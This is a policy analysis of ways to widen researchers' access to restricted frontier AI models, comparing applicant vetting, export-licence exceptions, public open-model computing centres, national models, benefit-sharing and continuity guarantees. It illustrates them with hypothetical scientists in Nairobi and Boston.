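The security objection to wider access is that more people would have dangerous tools before anyone had fixed the weaknesses those tools can find. Governments can reply that managers at a national laboratory know their staff and can supervise their work. That is a good argument for giving access to a few laboratories, but a weaker one for giving it to every university in a country. No one seems to have compared what British or American scientists produced before and after these agreements.

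### Vetting the person and the purpose

OpenAI already vets applicants for GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-science models, by organisation and purpose.

Checking applicants can work better than a rule about nationality. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply to use a dangerous model, and 4,000 of them are foreign. Ten of the applicants intend harm, and four of those ten are foreign. Barring all foreigners would stop four dangerous people and shut out 3,996 harmless ones. A check that caught half the dangerous applicants and wrongly refused 2% of the others would stop five and shut out about 200. It would have to refuse 40% of harmless applicants to shut out as many of them as the ban.

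Even careful vetting of applicants may fail to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can supply a genuine laboratory and a plausible project. A nationality rule would not reliably stop one either, because the service could recruit an American. After approving an applicant, a developer can still watch for suspicious use, limit the number of queries and close the account.

Vetting can also shut out legitimate scientists. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), Digital Rights Foundation asks who decides which users are legitimate and how researchers outside Western institutions will fare. GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is only for American universities, which gives some reason for concern. A small university doing harmless work may also have nobody who can answer questions about biosecurity. A national academy of sciences could vouch for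 several such universities at once.

Approval also stays with the laboratory, so a biologist who changes jobs has to apply again. Personal approval that moved with the researcher would be better for science, provided the new laboratory was secure.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applicants it approved or refused in each country. Those figures, with the reasons for refusals, would be the easiest way to tell whether foreign scientists are getting an equal chance.

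### Exceptions to export licences

If Washington again requires licences for a model, it could exempt some foreigners in advance. American arms-export rules already have a similar, narrow exemption that lets universities share some unclassified technical data with full-time foreign employees who live in the United States, unless they come from certain countries. The exemption does not cover students who are not also employees.

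An exception for AI models could cover all staff and students at approved universities. It would cost little and be easy to run, because the developer would check for university accounts instead of passports. Such an exception might have let whole campuses keep access to Fable in June 2026.

Within two weeks of the June order, the Commerce Department made one exception, for foreign employees of listed organisations. It lifted the controls altogether four days later, before anyone could see whether such an exception would work for a university.

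Officials could grant exceptions to foreign institutions by country or by individual university. Using the 2025 framework's list of eighteen allies would leave out every university in Poland, India, Brazil and Kenya. Approving universities individually would take longer but exclude fewer harmless people.

The main security fear is that a student might pass a dangerous ability to a foreign government. But the student could not copy the model itself, and an exception could exclude hacking tools while allowing ordinary research.

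### Public computing centres with open models

A public computing centre can download an open-weight model, run it on its own chips and let scientists use it over the internet, so the scientists don't need expensive hardware or a developer's approval.

South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing shares its machines with researchers across the Southern African Development Community, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). India's government funds a pool of about 18,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and subsidises their use by researchers and start-ups. If all of these chips were suitable and used for nothing else, they could run about 280 copies of Kimi K3, whose developer recommends at least 64 chips per copy. Each copy can serve many people at once.

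Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build this kind of capacity for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise storing the weights locally, since a foreign hosting service can cut off access to an open model as easily as to a closed one.

Scientists who switched to open models would give up some quality, since these trail released closed models by about four months on general tests. In return, no foreign government could switch off their copy, though one might still prevent them from getting the next model. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta to defend open weights publicly. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country's main model and its substitute could both be subject to American decisions.

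A public centre adds little risk of misuse, because the weights are already public. It may be safer than everyone running a private copy, since staff can check who users are, keep records and limit suspicious requests.

Brookings describes who can use the South African and Indian systems but gives no figures on the research done on them. A centre without engineers or steady electricity will not help many scientists. Where a centre has both, adding an open model to a machine already running should be among the cheapest improvements.

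### National and jointly built models

Training a new frontier model costs far more than running somebody else's. In their August 2026 analysis, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they call the working unit at the frontier, costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

Matching an older model is much cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Suppose last year's leading model cost $100 million to train. An equally good one would now cost about $35 million, while this year's leader would cost $350 million. A country could stay a year behind for a tenth of what the leaders spend on training, but its costs would grow as fast as theirs, from $35 million to about $120 million the following year. The calculation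 leaves out failed experiments and the knowledge that leading developers have built up, which Woodward and Rogoyski say money alone can't buy.

They conclude that no country except the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models. National programmes often depend on American companies anyway. About 70% of the projects in one index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

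Britain has a more modest plan. A group of British companies is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026. The machine draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Countries can share the cost. The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of it for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. These would provide substantial computing power, but Europe would still import the chips, and member states would have to agree on who used them. Smaller countries can adapt an existing open model to their own languages for a few million dollars. This may help teachers and nurses more than mathematicians, who usually need better reasoning from a model more than better language support.

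A new national laboratory would be one more place where someone could steal a dangerous model. But if its best model is a year old, a thief would gain little that open weights don't already provide.

### Benefit-sharing and guarantees against withdrawal

A country with little money and no AI developer of its own may depend on others to share what AI produces. Dennis and colleagues describe how countries and companies can do this by sharing inputs such as computing power and data, giving access to the models, or handing over some of the profits or tax revenue. Access to the models would help scientists soonest, while money would let a university decide whether it needed Claude accounts or a working generator.

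Leading countries could offer access to countries that promise to follow safety rules. This might give a poor country more influence than charity would, since both sides would get something. But Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could use the arrangement to coerce others. The United Arab Emirates obtained American chips partly by accepting limits on its cooperation with China, and a poorer country would find it harder to refuse such terms.

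Some proponents of benefit-sharing acknowledge that sharing powerful systems could put dangerous abilities in more hands, and suggest starting with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure. *Voice and Access in AI* proposes pairing wider access with safety checks that would satisfy the developers' home countries. These are mostly proposals, so there is little evidence of how benefit-sharing affects research.

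Access guarantees address a narrower problem, the sudden loss of a model people rely on. A contract with the developer can't solve this alone, because an American company must obey a US government order whatever it has promised customers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails.

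A guaranteed 30-day notice period would have been longer than the entire June suspension, which lasted 18 days. Officials would object that this much warning gives attackers a month to use a dangerous model. They could mostly answer this objection by promising notice only to approved hospitals, universities and agencies, while keeping the power to cut off everyone else immediately.

Allies may not trust such a promise. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from this that a guarantee from another country is never fully credible. They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open model in reserve.

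### Comparing the tools

Apart from the measured lag of open models, the entries below are rough judgements.

| Tool | Time to set up | Who it can reach | Closeness to the frontier | Exposure to withdrawal | Added misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free academic accounts | Weeks | Eligible academics in supported countries | Released models | High | Low |
| Priority agreements | Months | One country's scientists | Sometimes ahead of release | High | Medium |
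| Vetting by person and purpose | Months | Approved users in any supported country | Restricted models | High | Medium |
| Licence exceptions | Weeks, if officials agree | Foreigners at approved institutions | Same models as Americans | Medium | Low to medium |
| Public hosting of open models | Weeks at an existing centre, years for a new one | Anyone the centre admits | About four months behind released models | Low for copies already stored | Low |
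| National or joint models | Years | People in the countries that pay | Often six months to a year behind | Low, while chips keep arriving | Low |
| Benefit-sharing | Years | Potentially the poorest countries | Depends on the agreement | High if a donor can stop | Depends on what is shared |
| Continuity guarantees | Months to years | Users in the countries that sign | Whatever they already use | Lower, if the promise holds | Medium |

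### A cryptographer in Nairobi

Wanjiru, a hypothetical lecturer at a Kenyan university, studies whether the new post-quantum encryption systems are secure. OpenAI sells subscriptions in Kenya, and her field, mathematics, is on its list for free accounts, though getting one may depend on whether OpenAI counts her university as eligible. She could also try Anthropic's plan for scientists, which is open to academic institutions worldwide. Either account would help her write code, learn an unfamiliar technique or check a routine proof.

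Since 8 December, Anthropic has barred all its customers from using Claude to look for new attacks on these systems, so she couldn't do so with either a free or a paid account. A licence exception wouldn't help, because Americans face the same ban. A guarantee against sudden withdrawal would help only if it covered particular uses of a model as well as the model itself.

The best remedy for Wanjiru would be to vet each user and their purpose. Anthropic could let known cryptographers attack the new standards while keeping the ban on attacking older systems that hospitals and banks still use. Its programme for security professionals doesn't currently make this distinction. If it did, Wanjiru's published work ought to count as much as that of a colleague in Michigan.

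Until then, an open-weight model is her most practical choice. She could download one and ask it to attack any system she liked, although it would be weaker than the current Claude. She would still need somewhere to run it. South Africa's public centre serves a regional group that does not include Kenya, so her university would have to rent chips or help set up an East African centre. A Kenyan national model would be a poor use of money for this purpose because it would almost certainly be weaker than the open models she can already get.

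Wanjiru also needs to know about the weaknesses in current encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government. A benefit-sharing agreement could require confidential warnings to Kenya's authorities, who could then ask people like her which systems to replace first.

### A foreign postdoctoral researcher in Boston

Arjun, also hypothetical, is an Indian biologist with a work visa and a postdoctoral job at a Boston university. In normal times he has far better access than Wanjiru. As a postdoc he can apply for a free ChatGPT account himself, which a doctoral student can't do. His laboratory can apply for GPT-Rosalind through the plan for American universities. If the laboratory joins a priority programme that admits people by employer, he may get a restricted model before anyone in India or Britain.

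Which of these measures would help him depends largely on where he works. If he moves to a university in Pune, he cannot take the Boston laboratory's approval for GPT-Rosalind with him. A personal approval would then help him, as would India's public computing pool.

While he is in Boston, his main risk is another order like that of 12 June, especially if the developer could now cut off only foreigners. Neither his free account nor OpenAI's judgement that his research is legitimate would protect him, and an exception for allied countries might not cover an Indian.

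He would need an exception for everyone with an appointment at an American university, whatever their nationality. An exception that covered only employees, as the one in June did, might miss a postdoc paid by an outside fellowship. His university could also keep an open model ready, so that a new order would leave him with a weaker tool instead of none.

The exception would have to be in force before the next order is issued. In June Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, too little time for a university to work out which of its postdocs are employees.
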